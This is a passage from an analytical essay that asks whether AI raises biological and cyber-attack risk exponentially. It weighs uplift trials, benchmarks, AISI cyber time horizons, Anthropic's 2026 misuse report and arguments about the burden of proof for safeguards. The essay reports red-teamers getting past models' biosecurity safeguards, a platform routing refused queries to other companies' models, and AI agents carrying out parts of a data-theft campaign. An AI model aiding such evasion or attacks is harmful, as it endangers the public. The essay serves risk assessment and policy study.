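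Thorstad adds that specialists are sceptical. In *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, one of Thorstad's sources, Jefferson and colleagues (2014) treat several common fears as myths, including the idea that amateur biology could equip terrorists. They expect any real attack to use an imperfect strain and crude methods, and to cause far fewer casualties than the popular scenarios suggest. Thorstad also cites an expert's judgement that the Soviet weapons programme, despite its resources, never produced a biological weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Ord describes the programme's 9,000 scientists and its stockpiles but does not mention this failure.

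One commenter replied that amateur biology in 2085 could be far more dangerous than in 2023, and that nobody can have empirical evidence about it yet. This is a fair objection to using the Soviet record as a guide to the whole century, but it leaves the future risk unknown and doesn't support one in 30 over any other figure. Another commenter thought the risk would probably rise but found Ord's number too high, partly because vaccines and protective equipment will improve too.

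A commenter on *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk* made a more important point, that Thorstad is mostly writing about extinction. An attack that kills 100,000 people falls far short of extinction, so Thorstad could be right about Ord's figure even if the risk of mass-casualty attacks is rising.

Thorstad is right that a larger pool of capable people does not by itself establish a risk of one in 30. The weaker claim, that a larger pool raises the risk, requires only that some of those people would try and that some attempts would succeed. Thorstad wrote the post before results from any controlled uplift trial had been published, and does not seem to have written about language models and biology since. Righetti's model now supplies the steps that Thorstad found missing, at least for smaller epidemics, but the evidence for several of them, including the rate of attempts,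 is poor.

Cassidy Nelson, the co-author of the chain model, has a different worry about the focus on a growing pool. Nelson and Rebecca Hersman write, in a passage Mauroni quotes in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, that the field is "overly focused" on the lone virus terrorist and neglects states and terrorist groups. The pool argument has little force for these actors, because there are few states and a language model doesn't create more of them.

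### Whether defences keep pace

If AI multiplies attackers' success by 1 + g each year and new defences stop a further share d of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the risk is multiplied by (1 + g)(1 − d) each year. When g is 100%, defences have to halve attackers' success every year to keep the risk constant. If they cut it by 40%, the risk still grows by 20% a year, and if they cut it by 60%, the risk falls by 20% a year.

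Montague expects biotechnology to favour the defender more and more, because technology can make the early stages of an attack easier but cannot reduce their difficulty below zero, whereas defences have no obvious upper limit. This argument is about the long run. Attackers could reach their limit years before governments build the defences, and governments may not build them at all. Halstead describes one case in which defenders could find it hard to keep up. Future design tools may help people get around the screening of DNA orders, and the screening would then have to improve alongside the tools.

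The shape of the growth also affects how long a defence keeps the risk down. The experts in the survey by Williams and colleagues thought that two safeguards together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. That reduction would last as long as the safeguards did if the risk rose only once, but if the risk doubled every year, it would return to its old level in a little over three years even with the safeguards in place.

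## Testing the shape of the increase against data

Suppose the yearly chance of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths is 0.3% now and will be 1.5% in four years. The percentages are median expert estimates from Williams and colleagues, the first unconditional and the second for a world in which AI matches top virologists, but the dates are invented. Growth curves of several shapes fit both figures exactly.

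| Shape | Now | 2 years | 4 years | 6 years | 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.3% | 0.67% | 1.5% | 3.4% | 7.5% |
| Linear | 0.3% | 0.9% | 1.5% | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Sudden step in year three | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

By year eight the exponential gives nearly three times the risk of the straight line, but the two estimates alone can't show which is right. A third estimate, in year two, would have to be accurate to within about 15% either way to distinguish the exponential's 0.67% from the straight line's 0.9%. Righetti's range for the present risk from lone attackers is far wider than that, running from 0.02% to 1.4%, a factor of 70.

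Asking more experts doesn't solve this. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. For dangerous AI capabilities, their mean estimate was a 21.5% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The 95% interval was 16.9% to 26.4%, which does not account for mistakes that most of the panel shared. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of expert belief, not as real-world frequencies.

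Waiting for epidemics would not show which shape is right either, because the chance of seeing no such epidemic over the eight years in the table is about 80% if the risk grows exponentially and 88% if it grows linearly. Testing the shape therefore requires measuring something that changes faster or happens more often, and then checking how closely it tracks the risk.

### Biology benchmarks

Scores on biology tests are the most plentiful data. Ho and Berg plot results on 11 biology and chemistry benchmarks, many of them from a 2025 compilation by Lenni Justen. Models mostly scored below human experts in early 2023, but by mid-2025 they scored well above the experts on most of the tests and close to full marks.

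The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models over time on its own private set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions, on which people with doctorates score 38%. The best models scored about 23% in 2022 (40% below the doctorate level), passed 38% at the beginning of 2024, and reached about 61% in 2025 (60% above it). The score grew by a factor of about 1.6 each time, which looks exponential, but one more such increase would take it to 98% and another would exceed the maximum of 100%.

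As a test approaches saturation, with models getting nearly everything right, the score stops showing how fast ability is growing. Like success on a task of fixed length, it levels off near 100% even if ability keeps growing exponentially. If a curve flattens near the top, ability could therefore still be growing at the old rate, or it could have slowed down or stopped growing.

The steep part of the curve can mislead too. Researchers write new benchmarks to be hard for current models and lose interest in those that models have mastered, so nearly every test in use was chosen when models had plenty of room to improve on it. A chart of such tests will show one steep climb after another as long as models improve at all.

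The Virology Capabilities Test has more room left for improvement than most tests. According to *RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the models Anthropic compared scored between 40% and 57%. Mythos Preview was at the top of that range, but generally only matched its predecessors or beat them slightly. On another test, which covers very rare expert knowledge, SecureBio found that an unreleased OpenAI model did no better than OpenAI's previous best. These small gains don't look exponential, but they don't establish a plateau either, because they involve only a few models and the questions that models still get wrong are probably the hardest.

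Using the dates when models first passed human experts, or some other fixed standard, avoids part of the problem. In AISI's tests, models first beat experts at troubleshooting experiments in mid-2024, first wrote workable protocols in late 2024, and first beat experts at diagnosing problems from photographs in mid-2025. At the end of 2025 they still struggled to design a complete DNA construct. If each ability removed a different obstacle for a different group of people, risk would rise in a series of small steps. But nobody has measured how much risk, if any, each step added.

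Developers' system cards for 2026 contain many more scores, but their main conclusions are about whether models reach capability thresholds. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the company's 2025 models as "well below the threshold" at which they could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 still fell short of its threshold for help with novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Two months later, Anthropic wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

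Taken in order, these statements describe a clear increase. However, a verdict has only two values, so it changes in a single step even if the underlying ability rises smoothly. Together, the benchmark data support an S-curve in test scores and a fast rise in what models can do by themselves on paper. They don't measure how many people would use that ability to attack, or how often those attacks would succeed.

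### Repeated uplift trials

Trials that tested successive models on the same task would come much closer to providing the evidence this argument requires. Only Anthropic's virus protocol trial comes near this design. Its participants did worse with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5, then better with Mythos Preview. With about ten people in each group, these results are compatible with an increase of almost any shape.

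Results from separate trials can't fill the gap. AISI's nearly fivefold figure for novices writing a virus protocol is an odds ratio of 4.7 in the institute's own report, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. If 20% of the control group had succeeded, that ratio would mean about 54% succeeded with models, or 2.7 times as many. Zhang and colleagues found a similar odds ratio of 4.16, but the tasks were different, so the similarity is not evidence that uplift has stayed level.

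Even a well-planned series of trials would need many participants. Suppose that 5% of novices with the best available models complete a laboratory task this year and 25% do so in four years. After two years, the success rate would be 11% if growth were exponential and 15% if it were linear. A trial at that point would need about 640 people with model access, compared with 77 in Active Site's trial, to have an 80% chance of telling the two apart, even if researchers knew the first and last figures exactly.

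A series of trials of ordinary size could still detect a very large change. For example, detecting a jump in success from 5% to 40% between two trials with the same design would take fewer than 640 people. It would be much harder to tell whether the jump was part of an exponential, the steep part of an S-curve, or a single step from fixing one kind of error.

### Detected misuse

Reports of misuse cover what people have tried to do, while trials and benchmarks measure what could happen. In September 2026 Anthropic published evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons development, and to its knowledge it was the first company to do so. The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and includes five biological cases.

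Two cases involved research that could make a virus more dangerous. In the first, a military research institute was to carry out the work. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its models, and Anthropic's automated filter blocked it. The platform's developer then arranged for other companies' models to handle questions that Claude would refuse. In the second, a scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about bird flu and its adaptation to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models kept this work on its weakest ones, and the company judged the help was limited and mostly clerical.

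In a third case, someone had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour, for work on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The application proposed weakening a virus, and the filter did not block it. The last two cases involved toxins, which do not spread from person to person. The filter did little to hinder these either, because Anthropic had designed it to keep known catastrophic weapons from novices, and these users were trained scientists working on new compounds with possible medical uses.

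Specialists read the cases differently. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who saw the report before its release, called the findings "chilling examples" of state-sponsored work, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was more cautious. He pointed out in an interview with Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that all the pathogens are current health threats somewhere in the world, so studying them is not suspicious in itself, and that military institutes also do defensive research. Secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but scientists who just want the best tools also have a reason to get around a regional block.

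Koblentz's caution seems right on the published evidence. Even Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm. But the cases show that trained researchers, some with state support, value these models enough to evade restrictions on them. That fits the view of the specialists who worry more about skilled actors than novices. None of the five cases involves a novice or a lone attacker, so they provide almost no evidence about the people in Righetti's model.

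As evidence about growth they are weaker still. The number of cases that a company publishes is roughly a product:

published cases = actual cases × share on its models × share detected × share selected for publication.

If 100 cases occurred every year and the published share rose from 5% to 10% to 20%, the published count would double each year, from five to ten to 20, even though misuse had not increased. The opposite error is also possible. When a company's filters improve, people move to weaker models or to other companies, as in the first two cases, so the company could see less misuse even as the total rose.

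In four of the five cases, the discovery or the ban dates from May 2026, possibly because Anthropic's investigators looked most closely then. The company chose the cases in its report because they were notable, and it had published no earlier count to compare them with. Its one broader search covered 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but Gounder notes that Anthropic did not say how many were not.

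Repeating the same search every few months, with the same method and criteria for concern, would be much more useful because it would at least keep the detection rate roughly steady. It would still miss people who had moved to another company's models and those who run open-weight models on their own computers, where nobody monitors their use.

### Cyberattack

Computer crime should be a better test because attacks are common, much of the work is entirely digital, and researchers can in principle measure both what models can do and how much damage follows. If harm rises exponentially with capability in any field, the rise should be visible here first.

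AISI measures models' time horizons on cyber tasks, much as METR does for software. At 50% reliability, the horizon rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025, and AISI estimated that it doubled roughly every eight months, or grew about 2.8 times a year. AISI's later analysis, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, uses 80% reliability and finds a doubling time of 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026, or growth of about 5.9 times a year.

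The faster estimate doesn't depend on any one model, because the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model is left out. METR's data on software tasks imply 4.2 months over a similar period. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted. This is the best evidence of exponential growth in the debate, and it shows growth in the length of self-contained exercises that a model can finish by itself.

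But a rising growth rate does not fit a single exponential curve. Growth could be faster than exponential, or it could have switched from one steady rate to another, and AISI says it is too early to tell. Its tests may also be too easy to settle the question. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a fairly low limit on how much text it could process. Without that limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for them.

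AISI also tests models on two simulated company networks, where an attack requires a long series of steps. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack on one network in six out of ten attempts and on the other, where no model had succeeded before, in three out of ten. Nobody was defending these networks, and the model began with access to them. The institute says its evidence doesn't show how such abilities would work against real systems with active defences.

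Capability rises unevenly from one release to the next. Anthropic found Mythos 5, its June 2026 model, only modestly better than Mythos Preview on tests such as exploit development. That summer, OpenAI described its GPT-5.6 models as a meaningful step up that still fell short of Critical, the highest level in its framework. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach that level in cybersecurity.

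In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed attempt to estimate harm from AI capabilities. They built nine models of different kinds of attack, each with a baseline in which attackers use little or no AI. Expected yearly damage depends on the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success, and the damage per success. They then estimated how each quantity would change if AI reached a given score on two cybersecurity benchmarks, and combined the estimates by simulation.

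With the AI systems available at the time, estimated damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It was significantly higher still when AI was assumed to do every benchmark task reliably. None of the four quantities explained the increase alone. They are multiplied together, as in Righetti's model, so if AI raised each by only 20%, the damage would roughly double (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07).

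However, the nine models cannot be used to test whether harm follows capability, because the estimators had to supply the link between the two. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one scenario, and the team used language models to simulate experts and produce estimates on a larger scale. The human experts disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. The simulated experts predicted less risk than the humans, and that gap also widened with difficulty. The curve is therefore least certain at the high end, where an exponential and a straight line differ most. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

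**Incidents.** In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) gave a risk score from 0 to 100 to each of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share with at least a medium score rose from 33.5% in the first half of that period to 56.1% in the second. Earlier users mostly wanted help with preparation, while more of the later users wanted help with operations inside a network they had already entered.

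That is a warning sign, though it again consists of two data points, and a share cannot grow exponentially for long. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also included only accounts with enough recorded detail to classify, so the total number of attackers cannot be inferred from the figure of 832.

The scoring method also makes the score a poor measure of harm. Up to 35 of the 100 points depend on how far the model could enable the requested harm and on the kind of tool the person used, with automated coding tools scoring near the top. Another 30 depend on actual or potential impact. Scores can therefore rise because models and tools have improved, even if victims lose no more than before.

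The attacks in Anthropic's September report caused harm. In one, criminals took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including millions of payment card records. In another, they broke into a software provider and extracted the data of about 200 of its customers, and AI agents did nearly all of the work in part of that campaign. Anthropic says that AI has made such crime larger and more severe. But the suspected culprits were affiliates of a group that already had a record of large thefts. Nobody knows how much they would have stolen without a model, so the marginal harm remains a matter of judgement.

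### Has harm followed capability?

There seems to be no public series of yearly losses from AI-assisted attacks to compare directly with the growth in capability up to 2026, but total cybercrime losses allow a rough check. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If the total had been $500 billion and had grown 5.9-fold a year, as task length did in AISI's faster trend, it would have reached about $17 trillion after two years. People would have noticed a rise that large, so total losses have not kept pace with capability.

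The losses that AI adds could have grown exponentially without anyone noticing. Suppose they began at $500 million, a thousandth of the total. After two years of growth at the same rate, they would be about $17 billion and would raise total losses by a little over 3%. Estimates of cybercrime are far too rough to reveal a change of that size. After four years, the added losses would be nearly $600 billion, more than the original total. Steady totals in the first years are therefore weak evidence against exponential growth in the added harm, although they are good evidence that the added harm has not yet become very large.

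Harm may also follow capability with a delay. With one exception, involving the copying of a model's abilities, none of the misuse in Anthropic's report involved the company's strongest classes of model. Attackers mostly used weaker models than those at the top of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) chart. At the end of 2025, AISI put the gap between the best closed and open models at four to eight months. If that gap holds for cyber tasks, and the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, the best open model can handle tasks between about a third and a little over half as long as the best closed one can. A constant delay would postpone exponential growth without reducing its rate.

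Safeguards and defenders could change the rate. In two tests six months apart, AISI's specialists needed ten minutes to get past one system's protections against biological misuse and more than seven hours to get past another's. That fortyfold difference is far larger than the growth in capability over the same period, but it compares only two systems, and AISI has found a way past every system it has tested. In computer security, defenders report that recent models help them find flaws, which they can then repair. Only data on losses could show whether these repairs reduce losses faster than attackers can exploit the remaining flaws.

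If investigators recorded signs of AI use in the same way every year, for the same broad sample of organisations, a few years of results might show whether the added losses were doubling or rising slowly. Such data would be a much less reliable guide to biological misuse. A program can commit the harmful act itself by breaking into a network, but after it writes a good protocol, a person still has to do all of the laboratory work.

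## The case that the increase is negligible, and the replies

If nobody can measure how fast the risk is rising, that may be because it has hardly risen. This is still a respectable view. *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, published in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition in September 2026, reported that quite a few scientists think existing safeguards are enough.

The case for a negligible increase has four premises.

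1. The information that models supply is already public.
2. The hardest stages of an attack are ones where text does not help.
3. Almost nobody wants to carry out such an attack.
4. Controlled studies have found little uplift.

The argument that the increase is negligible can hold even if several of its premises are false, whereas the argument for exponential growth fails if any one of its premises is false. If nobody ever tried to cause an epidemic, for example, the increase would be negligible however much models helped.

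### Zero, undetectable or unimportant

"Negligible" can mean that the added risk is zero, too small to detect, or too small to matter. Hardly anyone claims the added risk is zero, which would require that no would-be attacker gains anything on balance. Whether an increase can be detected depends on the study. Active Site's trial, for instance, could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate.

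An increase can matter even if a trial is too small to detect it. Using Righetti's central values, a rise of one percentage point in science graduates' laboratory success rate comes to nearly 800 expected deaths a year, but a trial would need many thousands of participants to detect that rise. A small trial might also detect a large increase that barely changes the risk, such as a model tripling people's scores on a task attackers already find easy.

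### The information is already public

*Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, says that much, if not all, of the sensitive knowledge chatbots offer is available to anyone with above-average search skills. A US congressional commission on biotechnology gave the same reason in January 2024 when it concluded that language models did not significantly increase the risk of someone creating a biological weapon. Under the principle of substitution, a model that only repeats what a search engine would find does not add to the risk.

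The best reply is that a tutor differs from a library even if both offer the same facts. A library may contain the answer to a beginner's question, but the beginner has to find it, understand it and judge whether it applies to the problem. *Large Language Models and Biorisk*, by D'Alessandro, Lloyd and Sharadin, compares language models to a step-ladder, because their "personalized expert guidance" makes the barriers easier to get over without lowering them.

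Later evidence supports this reply better than the evidence D'Alessandro and colleagues had. They relied on the MIT classroom exercise, which had no internet-only group. They also point out that the know-how for making a gun at home now fits on a wiki page, but a wiki page is public information that people can find without a language model. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, everyone had the internet, and novices who also had models were more than three times as accurate as those who didn't. Extra time hardly helped the internet-only group. If a search engine were a full substitute for a model, the two groups would have scored about the same.

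Saving effort could also let more people finish what they start. If a model shortened a year-long project to three months, and people gave up at the rate Righetti expects, four times as many would finish, even though the model had told them nothing secret. A saving that large is possible only if reading and planning take up most of the year. If failed experiments take up most of it, faster answers might save only a few weeks.

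### Text does not help with the hardest stages

Montague gives the most developed argument for this premise. To cause a global catastrophe, a biological agent would have to spread by itself, because otherwise it would be only as powerful as the means of delivering it. It would have to be new to the defenders, who would otherwise have vaccines, tests and experience. It would also have to go through many rounds of design, building, testing and learning, like any other technology.

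An agent that is both new to defenders and effective is hard to develop. How an organism spreads depends mostly on its surroundings (at least 99%, in Montague's estimate), so nobody can work it out from the design alone. Laboratories exclude the complications that decide what happens outside them, so the developer would have to test the agent in the real world, or in something very like it, and test it again after every change. A familiar agent would need less testing, but defenders would already know it. Montague thinks someone who released an untested agent would almost certainly fail.

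Better models would not remove this obstacle, because the developer lacks data. Montague compares the problem to the equation Y = X + 7, which no amount of intelligence can solve without more information.

Montague concludes that only a deliberate and well-funded developer could produce such an agent, which rules out lone attackers and very small groups. States have the money but usually have easier ways to make war. That leaves organisations such as the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which might be large enough to pay for testing and small enough to escape notice. Montague therefore argues that governments should put more effort into intelligence work to find such programmes and less into controlling access to biotechnology. Montague expects screening DNA orders to achieve little, since anyone who could afford the testing could also get around the screening.

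An attacker's obvious alternative to a new agent is a known one, which has already spread in nature. Montague accepts that known agents are dangerous but argues that defenders' knowledge of them limits the damage. Montague's example is smallpox, which no longer circulates in nature. If it returned, officials would recognise the emergency as soon as doctors diagnosed the first patients. Vaccines already exist, so Montague thinks the outbreak would probably be "solvable".

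Montague's argument is about global catastrophes and gives much less reassurance about smaller ones. An outbreak could still kill 100,000 people before governments contain it. Even *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, which is sceptical of the danger from AI, includes a table that rates the barriers to making a known virus as medium and to creating a new pathogen as high.

Models can also help with more than looking things up. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the planning mistakes that misled novices in Active Site's trial. Jia and colleagues add that many laboratory protocols tolerate a fair amount of error, so a beginner with good troubleshooting help may not need much skill. These findings don't rebut Montague's argument about new agents, because a better design still needs real-world testing. They matter more for known agents, where production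 is a larger part of the remaining difficulty. Montague's argument is therefore a good reason to think that language models add little to the risk of a lone attacker creating an entirely new pandemic agent, but a weak reason to think the same about the risk from a known virus.

### Almost nobody wants to do it

American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences a year, according to Transformer. Yet the deadliest biological attack in modern American history is still the anthrax letters of 2001. The article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes that attacks by non-state groups have been basic, such as a cult's contamination of salad bars with salmonella. It argues that if biological weapons were easy to develop, more states and terrorist groups would have had satisfactory results.

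The misuse that Anthropic reported in September 2026 does little to change this assessment. The scientists in its biological cases had tried to hide the purpose of their research, according to The New York Times, but Anthropic was unsure what they intended. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that nobody had announced a plan to kill everyone "in a comic book kind of way". Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* quotes him calling the situation "incredibly nuanced".

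A nearly empty record rules out less than one might expect, however. There is no known case in the past 50 years of a lone attacker causing an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. If the yearly chance of such an epidemic is r, the chance of 50 years without one is

(1 − r)⁵⁰.

At Righetti's baseline of 0.15% a year, the chance of 50 years without a successful attack is 93%, and at the 1.05% a year of the main AI scenario it is still 59%. The yearly risk would have to be about 6% before the chance of such a record fell to 5%, the usual threshold for a surprising result. The record shows that successful attacks were rare before language models, but it cannot rule out a yearly risk several times larger than Righetti's baseline.

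The usual reply to the argument that attacks are rare is that an attack could do so much harm that even a small change in its probability matters. On Righetti's central values, an epidemic kills 2.5 million people, so an extra one-in-100,000 chance of an epidemic each year adds 25 expected deaths a year.

This reasoning can prove too much. Righetti's central values also imply a risk from every newly qualified biologist who could afford to equip a laboratory. Multiplying the chances that such a person could make the virus, get past the practical obstacles, try in a given year and start an epidemic by the number of deaths gives

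0.20 × 0.67 × 0.0000003 × 0.20 × 2,500,000 ≈ 0.02 expected deaths a year.

Ten thousand of these biologists would add about 200 expected deaths a year. Few people would close university biology departments for that reason, partly because the departments also train the people who develop vaccines. If the size of the harm made any increase in risk unacceptable, that would count against biology degrees, textbooks and search engines as well as language models.

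A more limited version of the reply holds. On the same central values, Righetti's AI scenario adds about 24,000 expected deaths a year, more than a hundred times as many as adding 10,000 biologists would. Both calculations assume an equally deadly epidemic, so the difference comes entirely from the change in probability. Anyone who appeals to the scale of the harm therefore has to defend the probability too, which is close to Thorstad's complaint about Ord. An extra chance of one in a million a year means 2.5 expected deaths, while one in a billion means 0.0025, and no trial could distinguish between those probabilities. Righetti gives reasons for the estimate, but the reply is limited by the poor evidence on how many people would try to cause an epidemic.

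### Controlled studies find little

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024) is the fullest statement of the sceptical case. Peppin and colleagues reviewed the public evidence on whether language models might help people find information and plan an attack, and whether specialised biological tools might help them design harmful agents.

They found four studies of language models: the MIT exercise, the trials by RAND and OpenAI, and one by Anthropic, which reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without giving its full methods or the statistical significance. None showed a significant gain over using the internet. The contractor Gryphon Scientific was involved in all but the MIT exercise, so the results were less independent than they might appear.

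Peppin and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack compared with the internet. They also knew of no study that traced the effect of better information through to the later stages of an attack. They judged biological tools to be unreliable, short of good data and hard to use without expertise. They recommended analysing the whole chain of stages, running experiments with clear controls, and concentrating on models built for biology instead of on all general-purpose models.

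Later work has overtaken some of these findings but not others.

| Finding or advice in 2024 | Later evidence | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| No significant uplift in information and planning | Zhang and colleagues found accuracy of about 17% with models and 5% without; biologists with Claude Mythos Preview also wrote significantly better protocols | Not for much of the work on paper |
| Concentrate on models built for biology | General-purpose models provided the uplift in both of those trials | Less convincing than it was |
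| No study connects information to later stages | Hong and colleagues tested novices in a laboratory and found no significant uplift in the main outcome | Partly, since no trial covers the whole chain |
| Other barriers may keep attacks unlikely even if information is easier to get | No trial has tested this directly | Still open |

Peppin and colleagues allowed for this. They described AI-enabled biological harm as a future risk and wrote that dismissing it "would be irresponsible".

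Others drew firmer conclusions from less evidence. In April 2024, *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, described an "about-face" among experts and presented it as a warning against premature regulation. ITIF argued that a ban on open models would have been a severe overreaction, and preferred biosecurity rules that apply whatever technology an attacker uses.

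That preference is easy to defend, because DNA screening can stop an attacker with or without a chatbot. The claim that experts had reached a settled view is much weaker. It rested largely on the trials by RAND and OpenAI, which could both have missed a moderate effect and which tested models from 2023. The developers' own view soon changed again. By April 2025, according to the forum post *how to solve ai biosecurity*, OpenAI had reversed its earlier assessment and concluded that its models were approaching "high risk". (A developer's warning is not a trial result either, so this reversal does not establish that the risk had become large.)

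The best remaining support for the premise is Active Site's laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues argue that its results make an average benefit above about 2.6-fold unlikely for a typical task of this kind. They also caution against using the trial to estimate "worst-case frontier risk", since later models, specialised tools and more practised users could increase the benefit.

### Whether trained people gain more

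Critics object that the laboratory trials tested the wrong people. A novice needs help with nearly everything and often can't tell good advice from bad, whereas someone with partial training may lack only one or two skills, knows what to ask, and can discard a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason models that do well on questions written by experts helped their participants so little.

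If that is right, models should become dangerous in the hands of trained people first, and uplift among experts would be an earlier warning than uplift among novices. A developer that waits for novices to succeed before tightening safeguards might act only after trained people have had dangerous help for some time.

History gives this argument some support. The US Department of Justice concluded that a senior researcher at an army biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters, and Aum Shinrikyo recruited people with graduate training in science. But Aum's attempts to use biological weapons failed, so sceptics can fairly cite the cult as evidence that training and motive are not enough. Its worst attack, on the Tokyo subway in 1995, used the chemical sarin and killed 14 people. David Manheim told Transformer that it could have been far deadlier if the cult had worked out how to release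 the chemical. Laboratory trials can't show whether a model would have solved that problem, because they don't test planning.

Results for experts in the paper-based trials are mixed. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, experts gained more than students, but neither gain was statistically significant after correction. Biologists with doctorates scored nearly twice as high on a virus protocol with Anthropic's models as with the internet alone. Transformer reports that models generally help experts work faster but tend to confuse novices by flattering them, leaving out details and showing poor strategic judgement.

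Other results suggest the opposite. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study gained proportionally more than Anthropic's biologists, although the tasks were too different for a fair comparison. The biologists also added little to what Mythos Preview could write by itself, which suggests that expertise may matter less as models improve.

Hong and colleagues tested whether prior experience changed how much a model helped participants keep cells alive. They found no significant effect of experience in biology (p = 0.27) or with language models (p = 0.12). But 84% of participants scored ten or less on a 30-point scale of biology experience, so the test mostly compared beginners with each other and is weak evidence about people with years of training.

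A laboratory trial with experts would be better evidence, but experts differ so much that two randomly assigned groups could easily be unequal. A crossover trial can address this. Every expert does one task with a model and a similar task without it, half of them starting with the model, and each person's results are compared with their own unaided work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation at the usual 5% level, an ordinary trial needs about 64 people in each group, or 128 in all. If the correlation between a person's scores on the two tasks is 0.6, a crossover trial needs only about 27 people. The main drawback is that those who start with the model may carry what they learn into the second task, which would hide some of the uplift.

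Even a precise result would not show which group adds more to the risk. In Righetti's scenario, AI doubles the share of biologists with doctorates who could make the virus, a gain of 20 percentage points. The share among people without a science degree grows tenfold, but that is a gain of less than one point. Among people who have already decided to attack, helping a biologist is therefore far more dangerous than helping someone without a science degree, but there are many more people without doctorates.

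The central values assume that 0.3 in a million biologists with doctorates would try to cause an epidemic each year. At that rate, they account for only about an eighth of the increase in the yearly chance of an epidemic. Righetti's plausible range runs up to 3 in a million, and at that rate the biologists alone would add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly chance, compared with about 0.9 from everyone else. Which group deserves more attention therefore depends heavily on how many trained people would try, and an uplift trial cannot measure that.

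## Who has to prove what before a model is released

Developers have to choose safeguards before anyone knows how many people would try to misuse a model. Suppose a trial finds that people with a new model succeed 1.4 times as often as people without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 2.6. These figures are hypothetical but very similar to the pooled laboratory estimate from Active Site's trial. Whether the developer should add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous biological questions, depends on who bears the burden of proof.

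The interval runs from 0.7 to 2.6, so whether the developer must add safeguards depends on who has the burden of proof. If someone must first show that the model adds risk, the whole interval would have to lie above 1. Since it doesn't, the developer can release the model without safeguards. If the developer must instead rule out a material increase in risk, and "material" means a doubling, safeguards are required unless the whole interval lies below 2. The developer would therefore have to add them here.

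Poor data lead to a different mistake under each rule. A trial this imprecise has only about a 54% chance of finding significant uplift when a model doubles people's success. If safeguards are required only once added risk is proven, nearly half of such models would be released without them. The trial has the same 54% chance of ruling out a doubling when a model adds nothing. If developers must rule out a doubling before they can release a model without safeguards, nearly half of the harmless models would carry safeguards they don't need.

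More data would not necessarily settle the disagreement. If a trial with four times as many participants also found a ratio of 1.4, both verdicts would reverse, so they would still conflict.

| 95% interval | Safeguards only if the trial shows added risk | Safeguards unless the trial rules out a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 2.6 | No safeguards | Safeguards |
| 1.01 to 1.94 | Safeguards | No safeguards |

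The larger trial shows that the model increases the risk but less than doubles it. The two rules now give different results because one counts any increase and the other only a large one. People who argue about the burden of proof therefore also need to agree on how much uplift matters.

The decision rule that Gupta and colleagues tested for Amazon requires proof of added risk. In biology, the evidence did not meet that standard, although experts' ratings of the model's instruction exceeded a warning threshold. Gupta and colleagues treat exceeding such a threshold as a screening signal, not a confirmed risk. If the developer had been required to rule out added risk, it would have had to show why the ratings did not indicate one.

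### How developers have decided

Anthropic adopted the more cautious rule in October 2024. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company stopped relying on tests it had specified in advance and began to require "an affirmative case that models are sufficiently far from Capability Thresholds".

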